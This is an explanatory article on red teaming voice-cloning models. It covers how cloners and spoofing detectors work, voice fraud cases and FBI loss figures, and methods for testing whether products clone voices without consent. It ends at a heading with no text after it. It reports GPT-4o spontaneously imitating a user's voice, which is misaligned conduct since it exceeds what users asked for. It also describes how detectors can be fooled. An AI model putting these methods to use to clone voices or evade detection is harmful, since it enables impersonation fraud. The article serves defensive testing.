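# Red teaming voice generation models: what the record of spoofing detection teaches

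## Voice cloning, spoofing detectors and red teaming

A voice clone is synthetic speech that sounds like a particular real person. Software called a voice generator produces it either from text (text to speech) or by altering a recording of someone else until it sounds like that person (voice conversion). People use voice generators for accessibility tools, dubbing and virtual assistants. Sun, Yang and Lyu note in *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) that people also use them for impersonation and fraud.

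Spoofing means presenting synthetic, altered or replayed speech as someone's live voice. A detector is a program that scores whether a recording is spoofed or genuine (an unaltered recording of a human speaker). Research papers call the detector a "countermeasure" and genuine speech "bona fide". Red teaming means trying to make a system fail or cause harm in order to fix it.

### How a generator copies a voice

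For most of the history of speech synthesis, copying a particular person's voice was laborious. Early systems cut one speaker's recordings into short pieces and joined them into new sentences, so every new voice needed a new database. The statistical models that followed sounded smoother but muffled. Neural networks improved the sound before they reduced the labour. In 2016, Google's WaveNet generated the sound wave directly and captured much of the intonation of real speech. For a while engineers still had to retrain a general model on each new speaker, but this is now mostly unnecessary.

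A typical text-to-speech cloner works in four steps. It converts the text into speech sounds or other small units. A network called the speaker encoder turns a sample of the target's voice into a speaker embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for recordings of the same person and different for recordings of different people. An acoustic model then uses the text units and the embedding to predict a spectrogram, a grid showing how much energy the sound has at each frequency and moment. Finally, a vocoder turns the spectrogram into a playable waveform.

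Voice conversion changes only the input side, taking a source recording instead of text. One network extracts the spoken content from the recording, another extracts its pitch, and the system combines both with the target speaker's embedding.

Speaker embeddings came from speaker verification, which checks whether a speaker is who they claim to be. Engineers trained networks to tell speakers apart, and the numbers these networks used to represent a voice turned out to be good for reproducing it too.

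Many recent generators replace the spectrogram with codec tokens. A codec compresses audio, and a neural codec does this with a neural network, turning speech into a sequence of symbols, called tokens, from a fixed list. A language model can then generate speech much as it generates text, by predicting the next token. Qwen3-TTS, an open model from Alibaba's Qwen team, works this way. *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a version whose codec divides each second of speech into 12.5 steps and represents each step with 16 tokens. One token mainly carries the content and the other fifteen add acoustic detail. The language model predicts the content token, a small extra module predicts the rest, and a decoder turns the tokens into sound.

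Qwen3-TTS can clone a voice from a speaker embedding alone, or it can take a voice sample with its transcript and continue in the same voice. The second method, which is the default according to *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026), preserves more of the person's rhythm and intonation. Three seconds of sample come to about 600 tokens, which is a short prompt for a language model.

Other designs add information about the speaker later. In CosyVoice 2, according to *Optimality of FSQ Tokens for Continuous Diffusion for Categorical Data* (2026), a language model first generates tokens from a codec trained for speech recognition, so a second module has to supply the information about the speaker when it turns the tokens into a spectrogram. It does this by extending the spectrogram of the voice sample. These differences matter to testers because each design can leave its own faint traces in the sound,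 which detectors learn to recognize.

A few seconds of speech are enough to clone a voice because the generator has already done nearly all of its learning on other people. Hu and colleagues trained Qwen3-TTS on more than 5 million hours of speech in ten languages, or roughly 570 years of audio. From that much speech, a model can learn how timbre, pitch and accent vary between people and which combinations are common. It then needs the sample only to identify which voice to copy. Researchers call this zero-shot cloning because the model isn't retrained on the new speaker.

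In *RVCBench*, a benchmark of open-source cloning models, Jin, Liao and colleagues (2026) found that similarity to the target rose steeply as the sample grew from a few seconds to around 8 to 12 seconds, about the length of a voicemail greeting, and then levelled off. Background noise or a second speaker in the sample made the clones worse. Speed is no longer much of an obstacle, since the smaller Qwen3-TTS model can start producing audio 97 milliseconds after a request, which is fast enough for a live telephone conversation.

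### How a detector reaches a decision

Detectors usually have two parts, which *Audio Anti-Spoofing Detection* (Li, Ahmadiadli and Zhang, 2024) calls the front end and the back-end classifier. The front end turns audio into features, which are numbers that describe it, and the classifier turns those features into a single score. Whoever runs the detector picks a threshold that turns the score into a decision.

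Most of the progress has been in front ends. The first detectors used hand-designed summaries of the spectrum and a simple statistical model. They needed little computation and did well on the kinds of spoofing in their training data, but badly on other kinds. Later detectors ran image-style neural networks over spectrograms or, like the widely used RawNet2, learned their own filters from the raw waveform.

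The strongest current detectors mostly start from a large pretrained speech model such as wav2vec 2.0 or WavLM. Developers train these on enormous collections of ordinary recordings, with no labels for real and fake. XLS-R, a multilingual relative of wav2vec 2.0, had 436,000 hours of genuine speech in 128 languages, according to *HyperPotter* (2026). The appeal is that such a model already encodes the regularities of real speech, so a fairly small classifier on top can pick up departures from them. (Generators draw on the same models. Hu and colleagues used WavLM to train part of the Qwen3-TTS codec, so one pretrained model now serves both sides.)

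Ge, Wang and Yamagishi (2026), in *What Do Deepfake Audio Detectors Hear?*, describe the standard detector design. An encoder converts each short slice of the recording into a list of numbers. With the encoder WavLM, a slice lasts about 20 milliseconds, so a four-second clip yields about 200 lists. The detector averages them into one, and a final layer converts the average into a probability for "real" and a probability for "fake". Ge and colleagues also built a newer kind of detector from an audio language model, which receives the clip and a written instruction to classify it. On speech mixed with background sounds, the newer kind was no better than the standard kind at telling synthetic speech from real.

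A detector's score comes with no explanation, and detectors with similar error rates can rely on different cues. *What Do Deepfake Speech Detectors Actually Hear?* (Staněk, Jirmusová et al., 2026) compared three detectors with the same WavLM front end and similar error rates. It traced which moments in a recording drove each score, and three researchers labelled those moments in 100 recordings. The detector with the AASIST classifier relied on silence and background noise, and treated unusually clean silence as a sign of spoofing. Another reacted to brief glitches in consonants and other speech sounds. The third responded to word endings and missing frequency bands. Natural breathing pushed all three towards "genuine". Most of the confident mistakes that all three made involved heavily compressed audio.

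A detector learns whatever separates real clips from generated ones in its training data, which may have little to do with the voice. For example, a detector that relies on clean silence to identify generated speech will do well as long as generators keep producing clean silence.

### False acceptance, false rejection and the equal error rate

Detectors make two kinds of mistake. A false acceptance passes spoofed speech as genuine, and a false rejection flags genuine speech as spoofed. Moving the threshold trades one for the other. Suppose a detector gives 100 genuine clips and 100 spoofed clips a score between 0 and 1, where a higher score means "more likely genuine", and passes everything above the threshold. With invented numbers, the results might look like this:

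| Threshold | False rejections (of 100 genuine clips) | False acceptances (of 100 spoofed clips) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 8 |
| 0.8 | 25 | 1 |

At a threshold of 0.5 both rates are 8%, so this detector has an equal error rate (EER) of 8%. Lower is better, and a detector that guesses at random scores 50%. The EER is popular because it summarizes a detector in one number that doesn't depend on anyone's choice of threshold. But operators can use a different threshold. A bank guarding large transfers might prefer 0.8, even though it would then challenge a quarter of its honest callers.

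Researchers find the equal error rate (EER) threshold after testing, using clips whose true labels they know, while a bank has to fix its threshold before the calls come in. One of the checks by Staněk and colleagues shows how much the two thresholds can differ. They altered the AASIST detector's internal features for the silent stretches of each clip, moving them close to the average for genuine silence. The EER rose only from 4.06% to 5.08%, but at the original threshold the detector now accepted 99.99% of the spoofed clips. Nearly all the scores had shifted towards "genuine" together, so the original threshold was now in the wrong place. The EER barely changed because it depends only on the order of the scores, which stayed largely the same.

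In the papers of ASVspoof, the main series of public detection contests, a "miss" is a genuine clip that the detector rejected and a "false alarm" is a spoofed clip that it accepted. Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2026), in *ASVspoof 5*, use the terms this way because they treat genuine speech as the thing to be found. Readers who assume that a detector looks for spoofed speech will read both terms backwards. The direction of the score also varies between papers, with a high score meaning genuine speech for Wang and colleagues and spoofed speech for Staněk and colleagues.

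### From checking identities to protecting listeners

A speaker verification system stores a customer's voice at enrolment, compares each later call with it, and accepts the caller if the two are similar enough. A voice clone can pass this check because it resembles the customer's voice. Research on detecting spoofed speech began as a way to protect these systems, with a special session at the 2013 Interspeech conference and the first ASVspoof contest in 2015. Before that contest, its organisers, Wu, Kinnunen and colleagues (2015), tested a standard verification system against ten kinds of spoofed speech. Its equal error rate rose from 2% to between 3% and 44%, depending on the kind. Later contests also covered speech meant to deceive people, as in telephone fraud and disinformation on social media, where there is often no verification software.

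### Where protection can sit

A developer can limit misuse of a voice generator by offering only preset voices, asking for proof of consent before cloning a voice, or closing abusers' accounts. These measures depend on the developer running the model. The Qwen team released Qwen3-TTS, including the versions that clone voices, under a licence that lets anyone download and modify them, so people can run their own copies without being asked for proof of consent.

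Developers can also build protection into the audio with a watermark, an inaudible signal added to generated speech so that software can recognise it later. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) announced the voice models behind ChatGPT on July 8, and by July 31 the company had added Google's SynthID watermark to supported audio from them. Unlike a consent form, a watermark stays with the recording, but only if the developer adds one.

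The last place for a defence is with the person or bank that receives the call. A bank can run a detector on the line, or hang up and ring the customer back on a number it already has. The recipient can't control which generator the caller uses. It may be a commercial service, an open model or something nobody has studied, and the phone line has degraded the sound. A detector's performance on unseen generators, those whose output was not in its training data, therefore matters a great deal. Success in one place is also weak evidence of success in another, since a product that refuses every unauthorised clone doesn't protect a bank from a caller who downloaded a different model.

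### What red teaming means for a voice model

The glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming* from NIST, the US standards agency, defines the practice as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". A fuller US government definition, in NTIA's *Glossary of Terms*, adds that red teams use adversarial methods and look for risks of misuse as well as harmful outputs. Red teaming is one part of testing, and *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, warns against using the term for testing in general. For instance, measuring a detector's equal error rate (EER) on a fixed set of clips is useful testing, but it involves no adversary.

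The misuse of voice models that matters most here takes two steps, and a red team has to try both. The first is to get the product to clone the voice of a person who has not agreed. The second is to deceive the software or person receiving the cloned speech. The detection contests are relevant to the second step, but they never tested whether a product would produce the clone.

Red teaming a voice cloning model differs from testing whether a voice assistant gives harmful answers. A tester can often judge an assistant's answer from a transcript, because the danger is in the words, such as advice on self-harm. With a clone, the words may be innocent, and the harm comes from whose voice is speaking them. "Hi, it's me, I've got a new number" would pass a content filter, for example. *Not My Voice!* (2024), a taxonomy of harms from speech generators, has categories for people whom a generator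 makes appear to say things they never said and for people whose voice someone takes.

OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) separates scored evaluations from red teaming. To test for harmful content, the company gave the models difficult prompts, some from real users' conversations and some synthetic, graded the responses for safety and published the scores. It used red teaming to test impersonation, speaker identification (whether the model will work out who is talking), childlike voices and scams. Internal and external testers worked in several languages, with the safeguards around the model switched off. OpenAI reports that in early rounds the models' behavior on voice cloning and impersonation already complied with its policy by default. This is somewhat reassuring, but the card doesn't give the number of attempts or their success rate, so outsiders can't tell how hard the testers tried.

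## Choosing the threats: what fraud cases show

A red team can't try everything, so it has to decide which attacks to imitate. Starting from what criminals have already done is more useful than brainstorming what a voice clone could do, which produces a long list and no way to rank it. The team can copy the sequence of a real fraud: who the criminals imitated, over which channel, what made the request believable, which check nobody made, and where the money went. Two cases that became public in the autumn of 2026 are detailed enough to work from.

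### Fideuram, February 2026

In February 2026 Paolo Molesini, then chairman of Intesa Sanpaolo's private bank, Fideuram, received a WhatsApp message that seemed to come from Intesa's chief executive, Carlo Messina, asking for urgent help with an overseas transaction. A caller who seemed to be a senior partner at a prominent law firm then confirmed the instruction by phone. According to Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026), the scammers had used AI to copy the lawyer's voice.

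Molesini told the finance department to arrange a series of transfers, mainly to accounts in China and Hong Kong, and €95 million ($108 million) left the bank. Fideuram soon noticed irregularities and alerted banks and authorities in several countries. With help from authorities in China, Portugal and Italy, it got back about €53 million. Roughly €36 million is still missing; it passed through a network of overseas accounts into cryptocurrency and has not been traced further.

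The two figures add up to €89 million, which leaves about €6 million of the €95 million unexplained. That money may be frozen somewhere, or the figures may come from different dates. The whole account rests on two unnamed sources, since both banks declined to comment. The sources also told Reuters that no Fideuram executive is under investigation and Milan prosecutors are investigating a foreign national who lives outside Europe. Molesini resigned in March, citing personal reasons.

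The fraudsters cloned the lawyer's voice but impersonated the chief executive only in writing. The request came by text, and the cloned voice backed it up. Reuters doesn't say whether Molesini had ever spoken to this lawyer. If he hadn't, the clone didn't need to closely resemble the lawyer's voice, and another fluent speaker might have been just as convincing.

The obvious missing check was a call to Messina on a number the bank already had. The finance department was in a poor position to catch the fraud because its order came from the real chairman. A detector run on his instructions would have correctly classified them as genuine speech.

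### The New York indictment, November 2026

On November 5, 2026, federal prosecutors in Manhattan unsealed an indictment against three men, alleging that they and their accomplices took more than $129 million from companies in the United States and elsewhere. ABC News' *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs* (2026) dates the scheme from July 2024 to February 2026. No court has tested these allegations, and the men are in Europe awaiting extradition.

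The alleged method is close to the one used on Fideuram, though no report connects the two cases. An employee, often in the accounts department, got an email in the chief executive's name asking for help with a confidential deal. The fraudsters then imitated the chief executive's voice, and sometimes face, in a phone or video call, according to the Associated Press story in ABC News' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026). The false executive sent the employee to another impostor, who posed as a lawyer at a major firm and said where to wire the money.

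The prosecutors itemize six losses, from $2.7 million at a bank in Rhode Island to $11.6 million at a British financial technology company. Bot Mutiny's *Three Men Charged With Using AI to Impersonate CEOs and Lawyers* (2026) adds them up to about $31.9 million, so the prosecutors don't identify the type of victim for about three quarters of the alleged total. The money went to accounts in nine countries and then into cryptocurrency. The US Attorney's press release doesn't say whether anyone has recovered any of it.

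The release is also vague about the technology. Bot Mutiny points out that the release never uses the term "artificial intelligence". The release attributes the imitation to "super intelligence", or "SI", without naming a product or explaining how the imitation worked. Most news reports translate this as AI, which is surely right. But a tester can't learn from the release whether the callers typed text into a generator or converted their own voices live, or how much of each executive's speech they needed.

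It is also unclear how many of the voices were clones. Greig (2026), in *CEO-spoofing scammers indicted for using AI*, reports that the men used AI to look and sound like the lawyers too. But prosecutors also say that one defendant mainly played British lawyers himself and kept a handwritten script titled "Lawyer Call". Acting may have been enough for that part of the scheme, because an accounts clerk at a Missouri hospital has probably never heard a particular London law partner speak.

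The script included lines to persuade employees not to discuss the matter with colleagues. Fraudsters asked other victims to sign a non-disclosure agreement, sometimes through an e-signature service such as DocuSign. Secrecy is plausible in a company takeover, and it keeps the employee from talking to anyone who might say the deal doesn't exist.

*Fake CEOs, stolen millions* (Edelson, 2026) describes a failed attempt at a New York investment firm. In October 2024, an employee got a message from the "CEO" about a deal, with instructions to sign a non-disclosure agreement and contact a lawyer. The employee authorized a $2.85 million transfer, but the operations department stopped it at the last moment. Edelson doesn't say what made the department suspicious, or whether the employee ever heard a cloned voice. Still, the attempt failed because a second group of people had to handle the payment,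 and apparently not because anyone noticed something odd about a voice.

According to the Associated Press, the indictment says that the men targeted thousands of companies. If so, nearly all the attempts failed, although "targeted" might only mean that a company received an email and didn't answer it.

### Earlier and smaller cases

The first widely reported case was in March 2019. The head of a British energy company sent €220,000 to a supposed supplier in Hungary after a call from someone who sounded like his boss at the German parent company. The company's insurer, Euler Hermes, gave the Wall Street Journal both the story and the explanation that the caller had used AI. The fraudsters called again to ask for a second payment, but the promised reimbursement had not arrived and the call came from an Austrian number, so the executive didn't pay.

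Five years later, fraudsters robbed the engineering firm Arup by staging a whole video meeting. A finance worker in Hong Kong suspected at first that their written messages were phishing, but he put his doubts aside after joining a call with what looked like the chief financial officer and other colleagues he recognized. Everyone else on the call was fake. He paid out HK$200 million, about $25.6 million (Arshad 2026, *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping*). The familiar voices and faces reassured him, which is roughly the role the lawyer's call played at Fideuram.

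Fraudsters imitate officials as well as executives. In 2025, callers using AI to mimic an Italian minister persuaded the businessman Massimo Moratti to send nearly €1 million abroad. Reuters reports that the money was later recovered. The FBI warned in May 2025 about a campaign of messages impersonating senior US officials, and warned again in December because the campaign was continuing.

In the best-known election case, thousands of New Hampshire voters received an automated call in a clone of Joe Biden's voice in January 2024, two days before the state's presidential primary. The call urged them to save their votes for November and did not ask for money. A political consultant admitted to commissioning it, and the US Federal Communications Commission fined him $6 million. The attack required only one short generated message and no live conversation, and the cloned voice was among the most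 widely recorded in the world.

Calls to families involve much smaller sums and more fear. In May, a man called a mother in Martinez, California, and said that a Mexican drug cartel had kidnapped her 37-year-old daughter. He played a panicked voice that sounded like the daughter's, apologizing and saying she loved her mother, and then cut it off. Arshad reports that the mother followed the man's instructions for five hours and wired $5,400 to Mexico from several places. When her daughter didn't appear at the grocery store where the man had promised to release her, the mother called her daughter, who had been at work all day.

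The man had ordered the mother not to speak and asked whether anyone was with her. This served the same purpose as the non-disclosure agreements in New York, since one call to the daughter would have ended the fraud. The clip was brief and full of crying, unlike the calm, read sentences in many speech test sets. It may have been cloned from the daughter's social media videos, where Arshad says scammers often find samples, or it may have been another woman crying. The local police are investigating, and nobody has published an analysis of the audio.

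### What the FBI counted

Individual cases can't show how common this kind of fraud is. The broadest count is in the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which covers complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center. In 2025 the center received just over a million complaints, with reported losses of $20.9 billion. Of those complaints, 22,364 (2.2%) mentioned AI, and they accounted for $893 million (4.3%) of the losses.

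The FBI counts a complaint as AI-related if the information in it "contains a reference to artificial intelligence", whether or not an investigator found that AI was used. A complaint about a fake trading platform that promised AI-picked investments would fit this definition even if the criminals used no AI.

The FBI also breaks the figures down by type of crime. These are the types where its description of criminals' methods mentions AI voices, plus government impersonation:

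| Type of crime | Complaints mentioning AI | Losses in those complaints | All reported losses of this type | AI share of losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 4,356 | $632.0 million | $8.65 billion | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | 135 | $30.3 million | $3.05 billion | 1.0% |
| Confidence and romance fraud | 626 | $19.0 million | $929 million | 2.0% |
| Employment fraud | 691 | $12.6 million | $363 million | 3.5% |
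| Government impersonation | 260 | $7.1 million | $798 million | 0.9% |

Investment fraud makes up 71% of the $893 million in AI-related losses, and much of it may involve no cloned voice. The FBI describes scammers using chatbots to hold thousands of conversations at once, and investment clubs using AI-generated videos and voices of celebrities and chief executives. It doesn't report losses separately for the two, so quoting the full $893 million as losses to voice cloning overstates what the FBI found.

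Business email compromise is the category closest to the Fideuram and New York cases. Criminals pose as an executive or supplier, usually by email, and ask for a payment. The $30.3 million came from 135 complaints, an average of about $224,000 each. It includes cases where the AI only wrote the email.

The FBI puts losses to "distress" calls, like the one in Martinez, at over $5 million, but doesn't say how many victims mentioned AI. Adding business email compromise brings the total to about $35 million, less than 0.2% of all losses reported to the FBI. This total is a rough figure for losses to fraud in which a cloned voice of a boss or relative could have been central.

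The FBI describes employment fraud in which job applicants' lip movements in video interviews don't match their speech, or their coughs don't show on screen. These applicants often want access to the employer's computer network, so the $12.6 million is a poor measure of the harm. An applicant who wants to hide their own voice doesn't need to sound like a particular real person, so this isn't strictly voice cloning, although the same generators can do it.

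The breakdown is also incomplete. Each complaint has only one crime type, so the figures should add up to the total. But the rows in the FBI's tables add up to only 13,496 complaints and about $799 million, which leaves out some 8,900 complaints and $95 million. The FBI doesn't explain the gap. If many of the missing complaints concerned cloned voices, the $35 million would be too low, but cloned voices would still account for a small share of all reported losses, since even the whole $95 million is under 0.5% of them.

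### A small part of fraud, or an undercounted one?

On these figures, voice cloning looks like a minor contributor to fraud. The trend points the same way. Reported losses to business email compromise were $2.95 billion in 2023, $2.77 billion in 2024 and $3.05 billion in 2025. Cloning a voice became much easier over those years, and if clones had transformed this type of fraud, the losses should probably have risen more than 3%. Criminals were already stealing billions a year by this method with ordinary emails and phone calls. (Losses to government impersonation doubled between 2024 and 2025, but fewer than 1% of the complaints mentioned AI.)

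The trend isn't conclusive, because companies may have tightened their payment controls at the same time, or criminals may have switched to voice clones without making more money overall.

Others think the count misses most of the problem. The trade outlet SecureWorld, in *FBI* (2026), calls the $893 million "a floor, not a ceiling", because it covers only the AI use that victims recognized and reported. Victims have less reason to mention a voice clone when it is convincing. The FBI similarly thinks many victims of investment fraud don't realize how far AI may be involved.

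A survey by Gallup and the Stop Scams Alliance supports the idea that FBI complaints undercount fraud, at least fraud in general. According to Arshad, the survey estimated that 15 million American adults lost about $68 billion to scams in 2025, more than three times the losses reported to the FBI. Respondents said that 12% of the scams they reported involved AI or a deepfake, compared with 2.2% of complaints to the FBI. But the survey also relies on victims' impressions, and "AI or a deepfake" covers much more than voices.

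The large cases are harder to reconcile with the FBI's figures. The five American victims that the New York prosecutors itemize lost about $20.4 million in total, two thirds of what the FBI recorded for AI-related business email compromise in all of 2025. Either these companies account for much of the FBI's figure, or some of their losses aren't in it because they fell in another year, the complaint didn't mention AI, or no complaint reached the FBI. Fideuram alone sent more than three times the FBI's figure, although an Italian bank would have little reason to file an American complaint.

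This makes an undercount likely for large corporate frauds. Calling the figure a "floor" still goes too far, because some frauds may also be wrongly attributed to AI. SecureWorld describes the $30 million in business email compromise as having a "confirmed" AI component, but the FBI's definition requires no confirmation. A mother who hears what sounds like her daughter crying on the phone, then finds her safe at work, may blame AI because it is in the news. Companies also have a motive to blame AI, since losing millions to advanced technology is less embarrassing than losing them to a persuasive caller.

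A forensic analysis of the audio could settle some of this, but none of the accounts above mentions one, and in many cases there was probably no recording to analyze. Even the better-documented cases rest on what victims remember, or on sources and prosecutors who haven't published their evidence. The New Hampshire call is an exception because it reached thousands of phones, and some people kept a recording.

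Press coverage also favors attacks that succeeded and caused large losses. The failed attempt at the New York investment firm came to light only because prosecutors charged someone over other thefts. People who hang up on a strange call from a supposed boss don't usually tell a newspaper. So the published cases exaggerate both how convincing clones are and how much a typical attack costs its target.

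A red team can tolerate this bias because the cases are still good evidence that a particular sequence can work, which is what a tester needs to build a realistic attack. But they are weak evidence of how often it works, so counting headlines is a bad way to decide how much testing each scenario deserves. It is better to give the most effort to attacks where one success is very costly or where an attacker can cheaply try thousands of people. The executive scheme should probably come first, since it meets both conditions if the allegation about thousands of companies is right.

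### Scenarios for testing

In every case above, the clone had to convince a person rather than software. A bank that lets customers log in by voice should also test its speaker verification, but these cases don't provide a scenario for that test.

The cases also suggest how to make a test realistic. For the executive scheme, the tester should send a written request first and then use the cloned voice to confirm it. The clone should also have to answer questions, since a real employee will ask some. For the family scheme, the clone only has to produce a few seconds of distress. The tester should also try to clone the voices of people who aren't famous, because a product that blocks cloning of a head of state may still clone a lawyer or somebody's daughter.

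The New Hampshire call is the only one of these cases with a publicly known generator. The security company Pindrop analyzed the audio and pointed to ElevenLabs, a commercial voice-cloning service, and the man who made the clip said he had used it. No public account of the frauds includes the generator used, so a tester can't assume that the criminals used a commercial product.

In the table below, the entries for attackers' means and available samples are partly inferred, because published accounts rarely cover them. The amounts under "harm" are what victims sent, though some got money back. In 2025 the FBI tried to freeze stolen transfers in 3,900 incidents and stopped 58% of the $1.16 billion involved, close to the 56% that Fideuram recovered. Speed matters because in both of the large cases the money was traced to cryptocurrency.

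| Scenario | Attacker's means | Sample available | Channel | Target | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive and lawyer confirm a secret deal (Fideuram, New York) | A false message or email, a clone that can hold a live conversation, a script, accounts abroad | Minutes of speech from interviews, results calls or conference talks; possibly little for the lawyer | WhatsApp or email, then a phone or video call | Someone who can order or authorize a large payment | Millions per victim; €95 million at Fideuram |
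| Staged meeting with colleagues (Arup) | Several cloned voices with matching faces | Public videos of senior staff, or recordings of past meetings | Video call | A finance employee who already has doubts | $25.6 million |
| Official asks for private help (Moratti) | A clone that can hold a live conversation, and a plausible reason for secrecy | Hours of broadcast speech | Phone call or voice message | Wealthy people, or an official's contacts | Nearly €1 million; possibly confidential information |
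| Mass call to voters (New Hampshire) | One prerecorded clip and an automated dialing service | Hours of broadcast speech | Ordinary phone line or voicemail | Thousands of voters | Lost votes and false beliefs about the election |
| Relative in danger (Martinez) | A short clip of a distressed voice, and an accomplice who does the talking | Seconds to minutes from social media | Phone call from an unknown number | A parent or grandparent, kept from calling anyone | $5,400 and five hours of terror |

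## Probing the product: can it produce a voice without consent?

Every scenario in the table above begins with a voice clone, and how to test whether a product will make one without consent depends on the kind of product. Voice assistants such as ChatGPT's speak in a few preset voices and give users no way to add another, so an assistant that starts imitating a real person's voice has malfunctioned. Testers therefore listen for voices other than the presets. A cloning service is supposed to copy whatever voice the customer supplies, so it can work as designed and still clone someone without consent. Its safety depends on a check of who gave permission, and testers try to get an unauthorized request past that check.

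### Assistants with preset voices

ChatGPT's voice mode has run on GPT-Live since July 2026 and has nine preset voices. OpenAI said at launch that it had safeguards against imitating a real person's voice, but didn't describe them.

The system card from the same day adds little. Its scores cover eight kinds of harmful content, such as self-harm and hate, none of which concerns whose voice the model uses. One of the two scored tests probably couldn't have caught an imitation. In that test, OpenAI transcribed recordings from real users, generated a response and graded it. If the model responded to the transcript rather than the recording, it had no voice to imitate.

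Red teamers started on a version with no safety training and did two more rounds of testing as OpenAI improved the safeguards. The model's behavior already complied with policy on voice cloning and impersonation, so OpenAI focused on areas where testers had found problems, such as sexual content and emotional reliance, and testers confirmed those fixes in the later rounds. This was a sensible priority, but it may mean that nobody tried hard to get the final version to imitate a voice.

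OpenAI doesn't list the languages, say how many people tested, or explain what they asked the model to do. It also doesn't say whether anything listens to GPT-Live's output for a wrong voice, as a classifier did for an earlier model. (OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page also lists a later card, for GPT-Live-1.1.)

The card for the earlier model, GPT-4o, was much fuller. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes more than 100 outside testers who spoke 45 languages and worked from March to June 2024. Ten tested an early version in single exchanges. Thirty then tested a version with the first safeguards, in both single exchanges and longer conversations. In the third phase, 65 testers tried improved safeguards, and in the last, 65 testers talked to a near-final model in real time through the iPhone app. The last phase matters because some faults may appear only in a long or live conversation.

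The tests found that on rare occasions the model started speaking in the user's own voice without being asked, a fault few people would have thought to look for. In an example described in The Decoder's *GPT-4o's unexpected party trick*, it shouted "No!" and then carried on in a voice like the tester's. This probably happens because a single network handles both incoming and outgoing sound, so the user's voice is part of the recording that the model is continuing, much like the sample given to a zero-shot cloner.

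OpenAI trained GPT-4o to use only its preset voices and added a classifier that compares the output with the chosen voice while the model is talking. If the two don't match, the system cuts the model off. OpenAI reported the classifier's recall, the share of wrong-voice clips it caught, and its precision, the share of its alarms that were correct. Recall was 1.0 both in English and in all other languages combined, and precision was 0.96 and 0.95 respectively. OpenAI concluded that the remaining risk was minimal.

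About 4 in 100 alarms in English, and 5 in 100 in other languages, interrupted a model that was using the right voice. OpenAI also warned that the system might cut off more conversations than necessary outside English. A difference of one alarm in 100 seems too small to warrant a warning, so the classifier may have done much worse in some languages than the combined non-English figure suggests.

GPT-Live has preset voices in ChatGPT, and developers who build on the model can add others by describing a voice in words or supplying a recording, according to OpenAI's developer documentation. If they supply a recording, they must add a second one in which the speaker gives consent. OpenAI limits this kind of cloning to eligible customers, according to its *Text to speech* guide, but any API customer can use a description without a consent recording. A tester should therefore check whether a description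 can produce a recognizable person's voice. The July card doesn't cover this, because OpenAI published it before GPT-Live reached developers.

Fine-tuning can also make a model drift from its preset voice. *Reproducing the Speech Labels of Qwen3-Omni's Talker* (2026) describes a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-Omni, a model that answers aloud. It kept its assigned voice when the questions were in text. When they were spoken in English, the similarity to that voice fell from 0.995 to 0.81 for one voice and to 0.74 for another, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The original model kept its voice when given the same spoken questions, so the fine-tuning had caused the drift. In one training run, English female voices drifted towards a Chinese one, which is a different fault from copying the user. Still, tests of the original model are a poor guide to how a customized one will behave, and testers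 need to speak to the model as well as type.

A model's voice can also drift during longer speech. In *NemotronLabs VoiceChat* (2026), similarity to a voice copied from a sample fell from 0.757 to 0.685 over longer stretches of speech. The developers measured this as part of speech quality. Their safety test, which the model passed with a 100% refusal rate, counted only refusals, so it wouldn't have detected a change of voice.

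An average over a whole recording can also hide a brief slip like GPT-4o's. *A Novel Automatic Framework for Speaker Drift Detection in Synthesized Speech* (2026) proposes comparing overlapping segments of an utterance and having a language model judge whether the speaker has changed. A tester could use a similar method to search thousands of conversations for the few worth listening to.

### What a test with no failures can prove

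A recall of 1.0 sounds conclusive, but how much it proves depends on the number of clips in the test.

Suppose a product fails in a fraction *p* of attempts and the attempts are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate that makes this chance 5%, and it is the largest rate still reasonably compatible with seeing no failures. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

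With 300 attempts and no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/300, or 1%. If the true rate were 1%, a tester would still see 300 clean attempts about 4.9% of the time. At that rate, a million attempts would produce about 10,000 unauthorized clones, so 300 clean attempts are limited evidence that a service is safe at that scale.

OpenAI's system card reports a recall of 1.0 for the GPT-4o classifier but doesn't say how many wrong-voice clips were in the test. If there were 30, and the classifier caught them all, it could still miss up to 10% of such clips in general. With 300 clips the bound is 1%, and with 3,000 it is 0.1%. The difference matters because so many people use the product. OpenAI says more than 150 million people a week talk to ChatGPT through features such as voice and dictation.

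The rule also doesn't cover attempts unlike the ones in the test. OpenAI's clips included other preset voices, recordings of various people, and cases where the model had picked up a voice from the prompt. OpenAI claims to catch all "meaningful" deviations, which leaves unclear how it treated borderline cases. The hardest case is probably a user who already sounds much like the preset voice, and OpenAI doesn't say how many such cases it included.

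A test of cloning services shows how badly the rule can mislead. *Attack of the Voice Clones* (2024), a report by the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, tested whether six popular tools would produce false statements in the voices of eight politicians. Each tool was tested 40 times, with five statements per politician. ElevenLabs blocked all 25 attempts for the five American and British politicians but none of the 15 for the three EU politicians, and 14 of those 15 recordings were convincing.

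A tester who had tried only the American and British politicians would have seen 25 blocks out of 25 and, using the 3/*n* rule, put the failure rate at no more than 12%. The failure rate for the next three politicians was 93%.

The 25 tests in that calculation weren't independent, because ElevenLabs either recognized a politician's voice or didn't, whatever the statement. They amounted to five tests, one per politician, for which the exact bound is 45%. Even that bound only applies to politicians like those five. Someone at the company had presumably decided whom to protect, and retesting the protected voices wouldn't have revealed who was missing.

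Testers should therefore count what the safeguard responds to. If it recognizes voices, 300 attempts require 300 people, because ten people reading 30 scripts each amount to closer to ten attempts.

### Services that clone on request

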